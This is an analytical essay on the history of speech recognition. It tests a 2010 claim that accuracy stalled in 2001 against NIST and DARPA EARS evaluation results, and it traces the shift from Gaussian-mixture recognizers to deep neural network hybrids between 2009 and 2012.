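In May 2010 the blogger Robert Fortner published *Rest in Peas*, an obituary for speech recognition. Fortner wrote that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001, before reaching human levels", that funders had then withdrawn, and that the approach of the previous two decades had reached a dead end. The essay spread quickly and is still a clear statement of the view that the field made no progress in the 2000s. Its criticism of the methods has proved more accurate than its interpretation of the test results.

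### What Fortner argued

Fortner relied on NIST's chart of its test history, in which error rates on conversation fell steeply in the 1990s and then seemed to level off in 2001, with about 80% of words correct. People get up to 98% right. According to Fortner, neither more data nor more computing power had helped since then, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon found no change when they checked again in 2006. The essay gives no error rate or test set for that check.

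Fortner's explanation was that recognizers rely on probability. "Serve as the inspiration" is ten times as likely as "serve as the installation", so a program picks the first when the audio is ambiguous. More text improves such estimates, and the supply had grown from about a million words in the 1980s to a trillion that Google released in 2006. But Fortner cited an estimate of 10⁵⁷⁰ possible sentences, and a trillion words cover almost none of them. A program that favors common words also tends to miss rare ones, which often matter most to the meaning. Attempts to give computers knowledge of meaning had stalled too. In 2005, Microsoft shelved MindNet, a network of word meanings built from dictionaries and encyclopedias. Fortner concluded that speech recognition needed artificial intelligence first, although people had expected it to lead to artificial intelligence.

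Fortner wrote that DARPA moved its funds elsewhere after accuracy plateaued, that none of Microsoft's speech projects still aimed at human-level recognition, and that NIST last tested conversational speech in 2002. The essay also quotes leading researchers, who had acknowledged in 2009 that nobody could collect separate data for every type of speech. Fortner took this as an admission of defeat, but the researchers' statement did not rule out that a better model could learn more from the data they had.

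The complaint about methods had credible support. Young had written in 2001 that the standard systems were climbing towards a local maximum, and their Gaussian mixtures were later replaced. Fortner was wrong about the replacement, which scored sounds better and had little to do with understanding meaning.

### The replies of 2010

Roberto Pieraccini, the chief technology officer of a company that built telephone voice systems, replied to Fortner in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He compared Fortner's verdict to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners cannot reach the moon. He argued that an accuracy figure means nothing without a task, and that well-tuned commercial systems got more than 90% right on average and close to 100% on narrow tasks. He agreed that DARPA had cut some funds in 2001, mainly for systems that converse with users, but thought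 the attacks of September 11 had redirected the agency's attention. He also expected that "some smart kid from a university somewhere" would eventually find a better approach.

Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* objected that Fortner had overlooked mobile phones, where Google and others were already offering voice search and dictation. Both replies are good evidence that the technology was useful, but Fortner had already granted that speech recognition worked well with narrow vocabularies. Neither shows that error rates on open conversation had fallen since 2001.

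A reader named Mark Bahner came closer to the truth in a comment on EconLog (2010), pointing out that Fortner had reproduced only the chart's Switchboard curve, which ended in 2002, and had left out another curve for conversational speech that ran to 2004 and was still improving. The Switchboard curve ended only a year after the supposed plateau began, so it is weak evidence of one.

Others agreed with Fortner. In Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, the programmer Jeff Atwood repeated the 80% ceiling and described saying "balloon boy" to a phone and getting a search for "blue boy". The same post also includes some evidence of progress. In 2004 Mike Bliss read a poem to a dictation program, which transcribed "it tries to understand" as "it tries to oven". When Bliss repeated the test in 2008, the program got all but two words right after five minutes of voice training.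 One poem read by one person is weak evidence, and the training may account for some of the improvement.

### What the tests recorded

Fortner's 80% corresponds to a WER of about 20%, close to the 19.3% that Cambridge reached in March 2000 on the Switchboard part of Hub5'00. The same system had a WER of 31.4% on the CallHome part, so the 80% figure does not apply to conversation in general. NIST continued to test English telephone speech after 2002, in spring 2003 and again in October 2004, when the evaluation also included Mandarin and Arabic calls.

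Two papers give the main results. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) describes the system with the lowest error rate in 2004. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) describes a joint entry by BBN and the French laboratory LIMSI.

| Test set | System | WER | Source |
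|---|---|---|---|
| Hub5'00, Switchboard part | Cambridge, 2000 | 19.3% | Hain and colleagues |
| RT03S, telephone section | Best entry, 2003 | 20.4% | Chen and colleagues |
| RT03S, telephone section | IBM, 2004 | 16.1% | Chen and colleagues |
| EARS progress test | BBN and LIMSI, 2003 | 17.5% | Prasad and colleagues |
| EARS progress test | BBN and LIMSI, 2004 | 13.5% | Prasad and colleagues |
| 2004 evaluation | IBM, 2004 | 15.2% | Chen and colleagues |
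| 2004 evaluation | BBN and LIMSI, 2004 | 16.0% | Prasad and colleagues |

The 19.3% error rate of 2000 and the 15.2% of 2004 come from different recordings, though later accounts of progress on Switchboard sometimes list them one after the other as if they came from the same test. The choice of recordings can change a system's error rate by several points. IBM's 2004 system had a WER of 16.1% on RT03S, 15.2% on the 2004 evaluation and 13.0% on a set of development calls. Those results differ by up to 3.1 points with no change in the recognizer, while the 2000 and 2004 results differ by 4.1 points. Even within RT03S, one BBN system had a WER of 20.3% on the Fisher half and 28.6% on the Switchboard half.

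Results on the same recordings are safer to compare. Between the spring 2003 and October 2004 evaluations, the best error rate on RT03S fell by 21% in relative terms, and BBN and LIMSI's error rate on the progress test fell by 23%. *The BBN RT04 English Broadcast News Transcription System* (Nguyen, Xiang and colleagues, 2005) reports that BBN's recognizer for news broadcasts improved by about 22% over the same period. Cambridge improved by 11% on fixed recordings between 1998 and 2000, also over about 18 months. Progress was therefore about twice as fast in the middle of the supposed plateau as just before it.

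The years from 2000 to 2003 are harder to judge because the tests used different recordings. Cambridge won the 2002 test with a WER of 23.9%, compared with 25.4% in 2000. Progress may well have been slow in that period, but a pause of two or three years would be much shorter than the decade that Fortner described.

### EARS and the Fisher calls

DARPA's funding also didn't follow the order described in Fortner's essay. Nelson Morgan, who directed the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, recalled in Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* that DARPA's spending on speech fell in the late 1990s, when people commonly called the problem essentially "solved". Error rates were still falling at the time, and the funding returned in 2002, just after the supposed plateau had begun.

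DARPA returned to speech recognition with a program under Charles Wayne, who had started the shared tests in the 1980s. Its 2001 solicitation, *Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text (EARS)*, set a target WER of 5% to 10%, to be reached within three years for broadcasts and five years for conversations. The finished software had to run in real time on one processor, and a team had to be able to adapt it to any new language in a week. In his 2002 speech *Human Language Technology*, Wayne put the starting WER for conversations at 25% to 50%. Intelligence analysts had far more recordings than they could listen to, and he wanted them to read transcripts instead.

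SRI, BBN and Cambridge University led the three main teams. Morgan's institute belonged to a fourth team, which worked on "novel approaches" without the same deadlines. In Nextgov's *Listen up* (2002), Elizabeth Shriberg of SRI said the goals were very ambitious, "but we have to achieve them to keep the program funded". DARPA's award notice, *Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text (EARS)* (2002), put SRI's contract at $4.8 million, with options for another $12.0 million.

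EARS also paid for much more training data. The Linguistic Data Consortium built a collection called Fisher by paying volunteers a modest sum to telephone a computer, which connected each caller to another volunteer and gave the pair a topic such as health or terrorism. BBN oversaw a quick transcription of 1,750 hours of these calls, and the consortium transcribed another 180. With the older collections, the laboratories now had about 2,300 hours of transcribed telephone speech, compared with the 370 hours BBN had used before.

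Matched comparisons show what the new data was worth. BBN trained the same kind of system with and without the Fisher calls and tested each version on RT03S:

| Acoustic model trained on | Language model trained on | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Older data | Older data | 24.6% |
| Older data | Older data and Fisher | 23.3% |
| Older data and Fisher | Older data | 23.0% |
| Older data and Fisher | Older data and Fisher | 21.5% |

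IBM found a similar effect when it increased its training data from 360 to 2,100 hours. WER on the same test fell from 30.2% to 25.9%, a relative reduction of 14%, with about half of the gain coming from the language model. Fortner was therefore wrong to say that more data made no difference, but it took a lot more data to get a modest improvement. If every sixfold increase cuts the error by 14%, halving the error takes between four and five such increases, or nearly 3,000 times as much speech. This is a rough extrapolation from one experiment, but it shows why collecting more calls could not have brought Gaussian-mixture systems close to human accuracy.

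### How the best systems of 2004 worked

The winning systems of 2004 still had HMM states, Gaussian mixtures and n-gram language models. They got their low error rates by transcribing every call several times, with each pass using the transcript from the one before. IBM's most accurate system took up to ten times as long as the recording and worked as follows:

1. A program separated speech from silence and noise, and a general acoustic model, the same for all speakers, produced a rough transcript.
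2. The system used that transcript to adapt to the speaker, including the length of the vocal tract, which shifts the frequencies of the voice. A second acoustic model then transcribed the call again. Its bell curves could represent correlations between features, which most systems ignored to save computing time.
3. A third model adapted itself to the second model's transcript. It had 849,000 simpler bell curves and took account of three neighbouring phones on each side.
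4. A language model with 100 million word sequences rescored the competing transcripts, and the system chose the most probable word at each point.

| After step | RT03S | 2004 development set | 2004 evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 23.5% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 19.7% | 16.6% | 18.8% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 16.1% | 13.0% | 15.2% |

The later steps removed nearly half of the errors in the first transcript. Speaker adaptation explains only part of the large drop at step 2, because the second model was also better trained. Using a different model for each pass helped too. When the third model adapted to the second model's transcript instead of its own, its WER on RT03S was 0.4 points lower. IBM also entered a version that had to run in real time, and its WER on the 2004 evaluation was 19.0%.

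Chen and colleagues considered a training method called fMPE their most important advance. It extended minimum phone error (MPE) training, which adjusts the acoustic model so that the transcripts it considers likely contain as many correct phones as possible. In fMPE the same goal also shapes the features themselves:

y = x + Mh

Here x is the usual short list of features for a frame, and h is a list of about 700,000 numbers that record how well the frame and its neighbours fit each of 100,000 bell curves. The matrix M turns h into a small correction to x, and training finds the M that gives the most correct phones. In a matched comparison on RT03S, a model with neither MPE nor fMPE had a WER of 22.1%. MPE alone lowered it to 20.6%, and fMPE followed by MPE lowered it to 19.2%. Chen and colleagues compared fMPE with the features that other groups were getting from neural networks, which also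 learn a flexible transformation of the sound.

BBN and LIMSI went further in combining systems by passing transcripts of the development set back and forth. Each laboratory adapted its models to the other's output, and the word error rate (WER) fell from 18.0% to 15.5%, then 14.4%, then 14.2%. NIST's voting program, ROVER, merged three of these transcripts into one with a WER of 13.8%. The laboratories then adapted several models to the merged transcript, and a second vote lowered the WER to 13.4%. The final system took about 18 hours of computing for each hour of speech, compared with 480 hours for the laboratories' 2003 system.

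### From transcription to translation

Chen and colleagues date EARS from 2002 to 2004, about half of its planned five years. Its successor, Global Autonomous Language Exploitation (GALE), was meant to translate foreign speech and text into English and pick out the information analysts needed. GALE had three parts, for transcription, translation and "distillation", according to Defense Industry Daily. IBM received an $8.3 million contract in November 2005. Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN* reports that BBN received $13 million in the third year and then another $5 million.

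Total funding did not fall. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2005) combines EARS, GALE and a related program on foreign text in a single budget line. That line was $43.5 million in 2004 and $45.9 million in 2005, with $54.1 million planned for 2006 and $55.3 million for 2007. The sheet does not list speech recognition's share separately, and that share may have shrunk even as the total rose.

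DARPA also changed what it measured. The Southeast Missourian's *High tech federal agency trying to build a better translator* reports GALE scores for the accuracy of translation into English. The BBN team scored 75.3% for Arabic text and 69.4% for Arabic speech. Recognition errors presumably account for part of that gap, but it can't be converted into a WER. The test also no longer included English telephone calls.

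The 2005 budget papers give no reason for ending EARS early. They credit the program with substantial improvements in speed and accuracy but still list unfinished work under its name. Pieraccini's explanation, that national security priorities had changed, fits the choice of Arabic and Mandarin, although EARS had included both languages from the start. Missed targets may also have contributed. In October 2004 the best WER on conversations was still 15.2%, and Shriberg had said that funding depended on meeting the goals, but the solicitation had allowed until 2007 to reach the target for conversations. If error rates had kept falling as they did between the 2003 and 2004 tests, they would have been around 9% or 10% by spring 2007, just inside or outside the target range. Keeping up that pace would have been difficult without another large increase in data.

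### Why the curve went flat

Progress may have appeared to stop after 2004 because researchers stopped measuring it, because money and people moved to other tasks, or because the methods had reached their limits. If progress continued unmeasured, a Gaussian-mixture recognizer from 2010 should have done much better than IBM's on the 2003 recordings. If money and people moved, the gains should have continued on the tasks they moved to. If the methods had reached their limits, even a well-funded laboratory with plenty of data should have gained little.

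The end of testing is enough to explain the chart, since neither telephone curve contains any evidence about the years after 2004. In *Re*, a message to an accessibility mailing list, Thibault (2010) agreed with a user who had observed that papers on large-vocabulary recognition seemed to stop around 2004. EARS ended that year, three years after Fortner's plateau began.

It is less likely that Gaussian-mixture systems kept improving on English telephone calls without anyone measuring it. If error rates had kept falling by about 7% or 8% a year, as they did from 1998 to 2000, IBM's 15.2% would have dropped to between 9% and 10% by 2010. No published Gaussian-mixture system came close to that on comparable calls, and a decade later the 15.2% was still a common reference point for the old methods. Progress on this task therefore did slow after 2004, although the tests Fortner relied on could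 not have shown it.

The move of money and people explains part of that slowdown, but gains continued elsewhere, at least for a time. Chen and colleagues report that fMPE consistently cut errors by 5% to 10%, compared with MPE alone, on tasks as different as Mandarin news and speeches in the European Parliament. BBN met or exceeded its yearly goals for translating foreign news in GALE's first two years. Bahner's comment cites a claim by Nuance, which by then owned Dragon's dictation software, that the software's accuracy had improved by 20% since the 2004 version. These results are for other languages and tasks, one is a vendor's own figure, and most date from before 2007. They show that the methods could still improve results after EARS, but they don't establish a yearly rate of improvement up to 2010.

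There is also evidence that the existing methods were yielding less. BBN's listed improvements between 2003 and 2004 sum to 5.1 points, of which 3.5 came with the Fisher data, while four changes to the models contributed between 0.3 and 0.5 points each. The gains from different techniques also overlapped. IBM found that MPE training typically gave less than half of its usual gain once fMPE was in place. Performance outside the standard tests remained poor. *Toward Domain-Independent Conversational Speech Recognition* (Kingsbury, Mangu and colleagues, 2003) reports that IBM's 2002 system had a WER of 32.0% on a mixture of voicemail, conversations and meetings. But fMPE was a new idea in 2004 and gave an improvement of nearly 7% by itself, which suggests that substantial progress was still possible.

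Diminishing returns and the loss of funding probably both contributed to the slowdown after 2004, but their effects are hard to separate because EARS had supplied the money, the data and the yearly test, and all three ended together. A good way to separate them would be to run a complete Gaussian-mixture system from 2010, trained on all the Fisher data and using several passes, on RT03S, where IBM had reached 16.1% in 2004. Most Gaussian-mixture results published after 2010 are a poor substitute because researchers built those systems as baselines for neural networks, often with a few hundred hours of speech and a single pass. Many of them therefore had higher error rates than IBM's 2004 system.

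## 2009 to 2012: deep networks replace Gaussian mixtures

In 2011, three researchers at Microsoft replaced the Gaussian mixtures in a telephone-speech recognizer with a deep neural network, which cut the error rate by about a third compared with a matched baseline. Researchers had first tried neural networks for this purpose some twenty years earlier, and the training recordings came from a collection released in 1997. The network's size was new, as were the graphics processors used to train it. Microsoft's best Gaussian-mixture system was already about as accurate as the network, but it used far more training data and transcribed each call several times.

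### Neural hybrids in the 1990s

From the late 1980s, several laboratories built hybrid recognizers, in which a neural network replaced the GMM. A GMM gives the probability of the sound given the state, whereas a network trained to classify sounds gives the reverse, the probability of the state given the sound. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(sound | state) = P(state | sound) × P(sound) / P(state)

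The decoder can again ignore P(sound), so it scores each state by dividing the network's output by the state's prior, P(state), the share of training frames that belong to that state. Suppose silence fills 20% of the training frames and one state of the vowel "oo" fills 0.1%. If the network gives a frame a 40% chance of being silence and a 2% chance of being that "oo", the scores are 2 for silence and 20 for "oo". The frame fits "oo" better, and silence had the higher probability only because it is more common. According to Hinton and colleagues, the division has little effect on some tasks but can be important when the training labels are very uneven, as when many frames are silence.

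*Multiple-State Context-Dependent Phonetic Modeling with MLP* (Cohen, Franco and colleagues, 1992) describes a hybrid built at SRI. Its network took in nine frames of sound, passed them through one layer of 1,000 units, and gave a probability for each of 69 phones. Used alone, the network did worse than SRI's ordinary recognizer, which had almost 40 times as many parameters. A weighted combination of their scores did better than either. It lowered WER from 4.6% to 3.3% on one Resource Management test and cut errors by 15% to 30% across six tests.

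The ordinary recognizer had three states per phone and separate models for different neighbouring sounds, so the group tried to give the network the same detail. Giving it three outputs per phone instead of one raised word errors by almost 30%, and the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley had a similar result. Cohen and colleagues concluded that a network should learn to tell phones apart, and that making it also distinguish the beginning of a phone from its middle made it less accurate. They then used separate output layers for the beginning, middle and end of a phone, and for eight broad classes of preceding sound and eight of following sound, so that no layer had to separate two states of the same phone. This design made 20% fewer errors than their earlier hybrid.

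Hybrids also competed in DARPA's official tests. Cambridge University's Abbot, whose network fed its earlier results back into itself as it moved through the recording, took part in the Wall Street Journal tests of November 1993 (Hochberg, Renals and colleagues, 1994, *Large vocabulary continuous speech recognition using a hybrid connectionist-HMM system*). It returned in November 1995 for a test with unfamiliar microphones (Kershaw, Robinson and Renals, 1996, *The 1995 abbot LVCSR system for multiple unknown microphones*). *Recent improvements to the Abbot large vocabulary CSR system* lists as a major advantage that Abbot performed well with one model per phone and many fewer parameters than comparable systems.

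Renals (2013), one of those designers, later gave a less favorable account in a set of lecture slides, *(Deep) Neural Networks*. He wrote that the hybrids of the 1990s matched triphone GMM systems on newspaper sentences but made more errors on news broadcasts and telephone calls. He attributed this to outputs that were whole phones without context, weak methods for adapting to a speaker, and training that was harder to spread over many computers. Hinton and colleagues add that nobody could then train networks with many layers on large amounts of data, and that the gains from a single layer were too small to challenge GMMs seriously.

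Neural networks were still used to supply extra features to GMMs. These "tandem" systems added a network's outputs to the usual measurements of each frame, and the Gaussian mixtures modelled both. Renals says this reduced WER by 10% to 15%. His slides reproduce a 2005 article by Nelson Morgan's group, which reported significant improvements from such features in NIST's 2004 telephone evaluation. Some of the systems evaluated during the supposed plateau therefore already contained neural networks.

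### How a deep network scores a frame

The deep networks of 2009 to 2012 were hybrids of the same kind, with more layers and, on the large tasks, far more outputs. Microsoft's Switchboard network of 2011 worked as follows:

1. The system took the 39 features of the current frame and added those of the five frames before and the five after. The 11 frames gave 429 numbers and covered about an eighth of a second.
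2. These numbers passed through seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each. Each unit multiplied every number from the layer below by a weight, added the results and a constant to get a total x, and passed on y = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which always lies between 0 and 1.
3. The output layer had 9,304 units, one for each tied triphone state. It turned their totals into probabilities that sum to 1 by the formula pⱼ = exp(xⱼ) / Σ exp(xₖ), where the sum runs over all the states.
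4. The system divided each probability by the state's prior. The decoder used the result exactly where it had used the GMM's score.

The network had about 45 million weights, 19 million of them in the output layer.

The network needed a correct state for every training frame, and a GMM recognizer supplied these labels. Given the correct transcript of a recording, the GMM system worked out which state most probably produced each frame, which is called forced alignment. Training then used back-propagation to adjust the network's weights and raise the probability of the labelled state. Back-propagation works backwards from the output layer and calculates how much a small change in each weight would improve the result. According to *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seide and Li, 2012), a short summary of the Microsoft work, the network itself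 replaced the GMM as the source of labels midway through training. The tied states also came from the GMM system, so the new acoustic model depended on the one it replaced.

Hinton and colleagues give two reasons why a network should fit speech better. Each bell curve in a GMM covers only a small region of possible sounds, so only a small fraction of the training data determines its parameters, while a large share of the data affects every weight in a network. The bell curves in most systems also assumed that the features were roughly independent. Neighboring frames are very similar, which violates this assumption, so a GMM gained little from taking 11 of them as input at once.

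Deep networks were difficult to train. As back-propagation moves down through many layers, the corrections can become very small or very uneven, and a network with millions of weights can also fit accidents of its training data. Hinton's group in Toronto had introduced a remedy in 2006, called pretraining, which trained one layer at a time without any labels. Each layer learned to represent the layer below it well enough to reconstruct it. For a unit i in the lower layer and a unit j in the upper one, the weight between them changed by

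Δw = ε (⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ reconstruction)

Here vᵢ and hⱼ are the activities of the two units, the angle brackets mean an average, and ε sets the size of the step. The weight grows if the two units are active together more often on real speech than on the network's reconstruction of it. After training one layer, the researchers used its outputs as training data for the next. After the last layer, they added the output units and trained the whole network with labels. Yu and colleagues still called pretraining a "key enabler" in 2012, along with graphics processors.

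### Phone recognition on TIMIT

The Toronto group began in 2009 with TIMIT, the phone-recognition test on read sentences, which is small enough for hundreds of trials. It varied the number of hidden layers from one to eight, the units per layer from 512 to 3,072, and the input from 7 to 37 frames. Networks with more than one hidden layer always beat those with only one, but the exact sizes made little difference. Hinton and colleagues warn that gains on TIMIT don't always carry over to larger tasks.

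| System | Phone error on TIMIT |
|---|---|
| Triphone GMM, Bayesian training | 25.6% |
| Best earlier result listed (a combination of different classifiers) | 24.4% |
| Six-layer network without pretraining | 23.4% |
| Six-layer network with pretraining | 22.4% |
| Triphone GMM, discriminative training | 21.7% |
| Eight-layer network with pretraining and simpler features | 20.7% |

The network with a 22.4% error rate beat the earlier published results, but at about the same time Tara Sainath and colleagues made a similar improvement with a GMM system by applying standard techniques from large-vocabulary recognition to TIMIT. Part of the network's apparent lead came about because few people had tried the best existing methods on TIMIT. The best GMM system in the table has a lower error rate than the first pretrained network, and the eight-layer network's error rate is only about 5% lower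 than that GMM system's.

The eight-layer network also took the energy measurements of each frame as uncompressed input. Recognizers normally compress them into nearly independent features because Gaussian mixtures need them in that form. Networks don't require this, and skipping the compression lowered the phone error by 1.7 points, compared with 1.0 point for pretraining.

### Bing voice search

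George Dahl, a student in Toronto, took the method to Microsoft as an intern. *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs* (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2011) tested it on spoken phone requests for businesses and places. The recordings contained music, other voices, accents and hesitations. Requests averaged about two words, and a single transcription error usually forces the user to repeat the whole request, so the researchers measured the share of requests transcribed entirely correctly.

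All the new models trained on the same 24 hours of speech. The best GMM system got 63.8% of test requests right and the best network 69.6%, a 16% reduction in errors. An older GMM system, trained on 2,100 hours, got 62.9% right. But it had not had discriminative training, and about 10% of its automatically collected transcripts were wrong, so comparing it with the network can exaggerate how efficiently the network used data.

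The group's most important change was to the outputs. Earlier deep networks had predicted the states of whole phones, as on TIMIT. Dahl and colleagues used the 761 tied triphone states of the GMM system instead, and they compared the two choices on a separate development set:

| Model | Requests correct |
|---|---|
| Best GMM | 65.5% |
| One hidden layer, phone states | 59.3% |
| Three hidden layers, phone states | 64.2% |
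| One hidden layer, triphone states | 68.1% |
| Three hidden layers, triphone states | 69.6% |
| Five hidden layers, triphone states | 70.3% |
| Five hidden layers, triphone states, better labels and retuned HMM | 71.8% |

Even a pretrained three-layer network was less accurate than the best GMM when its outputs were phone states. With triphone states, a single layer beat the GMM, with pretraining (68.1%) or without it (68.0%). Similarly detailed outputs had failed at SRI in 1992, but SRI used a far smaller network and only about a million frames of training data, less than three hours of speech. Its result may have been correct for its time, but its influence lasted after those conditions had changed. Seide, Li and colleagues write in *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription* that researchers had long assumed thousands of triphone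 states were too many for a network to model accurately, until the Bing experiment changed their minds.

### The Switchboard result of 2011

Bing's recordings were private, so outsiders could not compare their own systems with the network. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, moved to the public telephone tests. They trained a GMM system and a network on the same 309 hours of Switchboard calls, with the same 9,304 tied states and the same language model. Both transcribed each call in a single pass without adapting to the speaker. Yu and colleagues list the results beside those of Microsoft's best GMM system, which had trained on 2,000 hours of calls, adapted to each speaker, and combined several passes:

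| Test | GMM, 309 hours | Network, 309 hours | Relative reduction | Best GMM, 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT03S, Fisher half | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% | 18.6% |
| RT03S, Switchboard half | 37.6% | 27.5% | 27% | 25.2% |
| Hub5'00, Switchboard part | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% | 17.1% |
| Voicemail | 30.8% | 22.9% | 26% | not given |
| Teleconferences | 33.9% | 24.4% | 28% | not given |

The matched gain is very large by the field's standards. For comparison, IBM's fMPE had reduced errors on RT03S by about 7% in 2004. The matched gain also appeared on voicemail and teleconferences, which sound quite different from the training calls, so it was not specific to one test.

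The team learned late that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard part of the Hub5'00 test set also appear in the training data, in other conversations. They had also used that test set for development. The relative gain was the same on the Fisher half of RT03S, which shares no speakers with the training data, so the overlap probably didn't inflate the gain on Hub5'00. The 16.1% may still be lower than the system's error rate on new speakers.

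### Why the best error rates barely moved

Against Microsoft's own best GMM system, the network was 0.1 points better on the Fisher half of RT03S, one point better on Hub5'00, and 2.3 points worse on the Switchboard half of RT03S. The best GMM system had reached nearly the same accuracy by other means, and many of those means turned out to correct the same errors as the network. Seide and colleagues added the standard refinements one at a time to a GMM and to a seven-layer network, both trained on the 309 hours, and tested them on Hub5'00:

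| Refinements | GMM | Network | Network's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 17.0% | 41% |
| A learned compression of the features, and discriminative training for the GMM | 23.6% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Also a correction for the length of the speaker's vocal tract | 21.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Also a further adaptation to each speaker | 20.4% | 16.4% | 20% |

The refinements cut the GMM's error rate by more than eight points and the network's by less than one. The researchers were surprised that the vocal-tract correction helped the network so little, and concluded that the network had largely learned by itself to ignore differences in the size of speakers' vocal tracts. They could truthfully have reported the network's advantage as 41% without the refinements or 20% with them.

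In the last row, the GMM's error rate is still well above the network's. Microsoft lowered its best GMM system's error rate from about 20% to 17.1% by using more Gaussians, almost seven times as much speech and a vote among several recognizers, none of which the network used.

The record WER on RT03S was lower than any of Microsoft's results. IBM's 2004 system had a WER of 16.1% on the whole telephone section, which includes both halves. If the halves count equally, the 2011 network had about 23% on that section, and Microsoft's best GMM system had about 22%. The best entry in the 2003 evaluation, eight years before the network, had 20.4%. Seide and colleagues cite 17% to 18% for systems with 2,000 hours of training data on similar, more recent tests. The comparison on Hub5'00 is less complete because the 2004 teams reported their main results on other test sets.

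Seide's team designed the experiment to isolate one component, so losing to IBM does not count against it. IBM's system made several passes, and the first alone had a WER of 28.0% on RT03S, even with about 2,100 hours of training data. When Seide's team added both kinds of speaker adaptation to the network, its WER fell to 16.9% on the Fisher half of RT03S and 15.5% on Hub5'00, about 9% below Microsoft's best GMM system on each. The improvement in the best telephone transcripts was closer to 9% than to the 33% in the abstract, and even 9% would overstate the gain on RT03S as a whole.

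### What caused the gain

Seide and colleagues also built up the network in steps, which separates some of the causes:

| Model | Hub5'00, Switchboard part | RT03S, Fisher half |
|---|---|---|
| GMM | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame of input | 26.0% | 29.4% |
| Five neighboring frames added on each side | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers with the same number of weights | 17.1% | 19.6% |
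| New labels from the network's own alignment | 16.4% | 18.6% |
| About two thirds of the weights set to zero | 16.1% | 18.5% |

Replacing the GMM with a neural network did not by itself reduce errors. A network with one layer and one frame of input made 10% more errors than the GMM on Hub5'00. Adding neighboring frames removed 14% of the network's errors, nearly twice what GMM systems usually gained from them, and left it with slightly fewer errors than the GMM. This is roughly the best a hybrid with 1990s depth could have done on this test, even with modern outputs and far more data than SRI had.

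Using seven layers instead of one cut the error rate by another 24%. Both networks had the same number of weights, so the arrangement of the weights mattered more than their number. A single-layer network widened to about 16,000 units still had a WER of 22.1%. The usual explanation is that higher layers can reuse what lower layers have detected, so the network does not have to learn every combination separately. The benefit levelled off at about seven layers, and networks with nine and eleven layers were only 0.1 points better.

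Pretraining mattered much less than its reputation suggested. Without it, WER was nearly two points higher in networks with two or three hidden layers, but only 0.3 points higher with seven. A seven-layer network trained from random weights therefore had a WER of about 17.4%, still 26% below the GMM's. The team got slightly better results than with the Toronto method from a simpler procedure that used the ordinary labels from the beginning. They briefly trained a network with one hidden layer, inserted another layer, trained again, and so on. By 2012 Hinton, who had invented pretraining for deep networks, and his colleagues agreed that carefully chosen initial random weights could save about as much training time as pretraining. They still expected pretraining to help when labelled speech was scarce.

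Looking back, they attributed most of the gain to neighboring frames and tied triphone states. Yu and colleagues also credit depth, and the Switchboard steps support them, since depth brought the largest single improvement. However, the contribution of each step depends on the order. The team added depth to a network that already had neighboring frames and triphone outputs, and nobody reported a seven-layer Switchboard network without them. The Bing results suggest that such a network would have been disappointing, because a three-layer network with phone states did not beat the GMM there.

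### Graphics processors and data

Dahl and colleagues found that a graphics processor, a chip designed to draw images by doing many simple calculations at once, trained their network about 30 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Training their best Bing model on 24 hours of speech took about four days, and would have taken four months on an ordinary processor. The Switchboard network took about 30 days even with graphics processors. With a similar slowdown, one model would have taken about two and a half years, too long for a laboratory to try many variations.

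A GMM's training divides easily among many machines, each working on its own share of the recordings. But Seide's team could not usefully divide the network's training among servers, because the weights changed about every thousand frames and the next thousand needed the new weights. A second graphics processor in the same computer made training only 25% faster. The team named training speed as the main obstacle to wider use, since companies already had tens of thousands of hours of speech.

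The Switchboard calls had been available for over a decade, and the GMM baseline used the same ones, so new data does not explain the 2011 result. But the network needed a lot of labelled speech and kept improving with more. Hinton and colleagues report that on the Bing task, doubling the labelled recordings to 48 hours raised accuracy from 69.6% to 71.7%. Using the extra recordings only for pretraining, without labels, raised it only to 69.8%.

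The timing therefore depended mostly on hardware. Back-propagation dates from the 1980s, hybrids from about 1990, and tied triphone states from the early 1990s. An experiment like Seide's was probably possible by 2004, at great expense, but most researchers believed that networks could not handle triphone states, so they had little reason to fund it. Graphics processors made the experiment cheap enough for an intern to test that belief.

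### Google, YouTube and broadcast news

Google and IBM soon repeated the comparison on their own tasks. Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, trained networks on 5,870 hours of speech from Google's voice service and 1,400 hours from YouTube, much more than anyone had reported using with such networks before. IBM used 50 hours of news broadcasts. Hinton and colleagues collected the results, which are easier to interpret when the type of baseline stands beside them:

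| Task | GMM baseline | GMM error | Network error | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (RT03S, Fisher half) | Same data, no speaker adaptation | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Google Voice Input | Much more data, no speaker adaptation | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (whole requests) | Same data, no speaker adaptation | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube | Same data, with speaker adaptation | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
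| Broadcast news | Same data, with speaker adaptation | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

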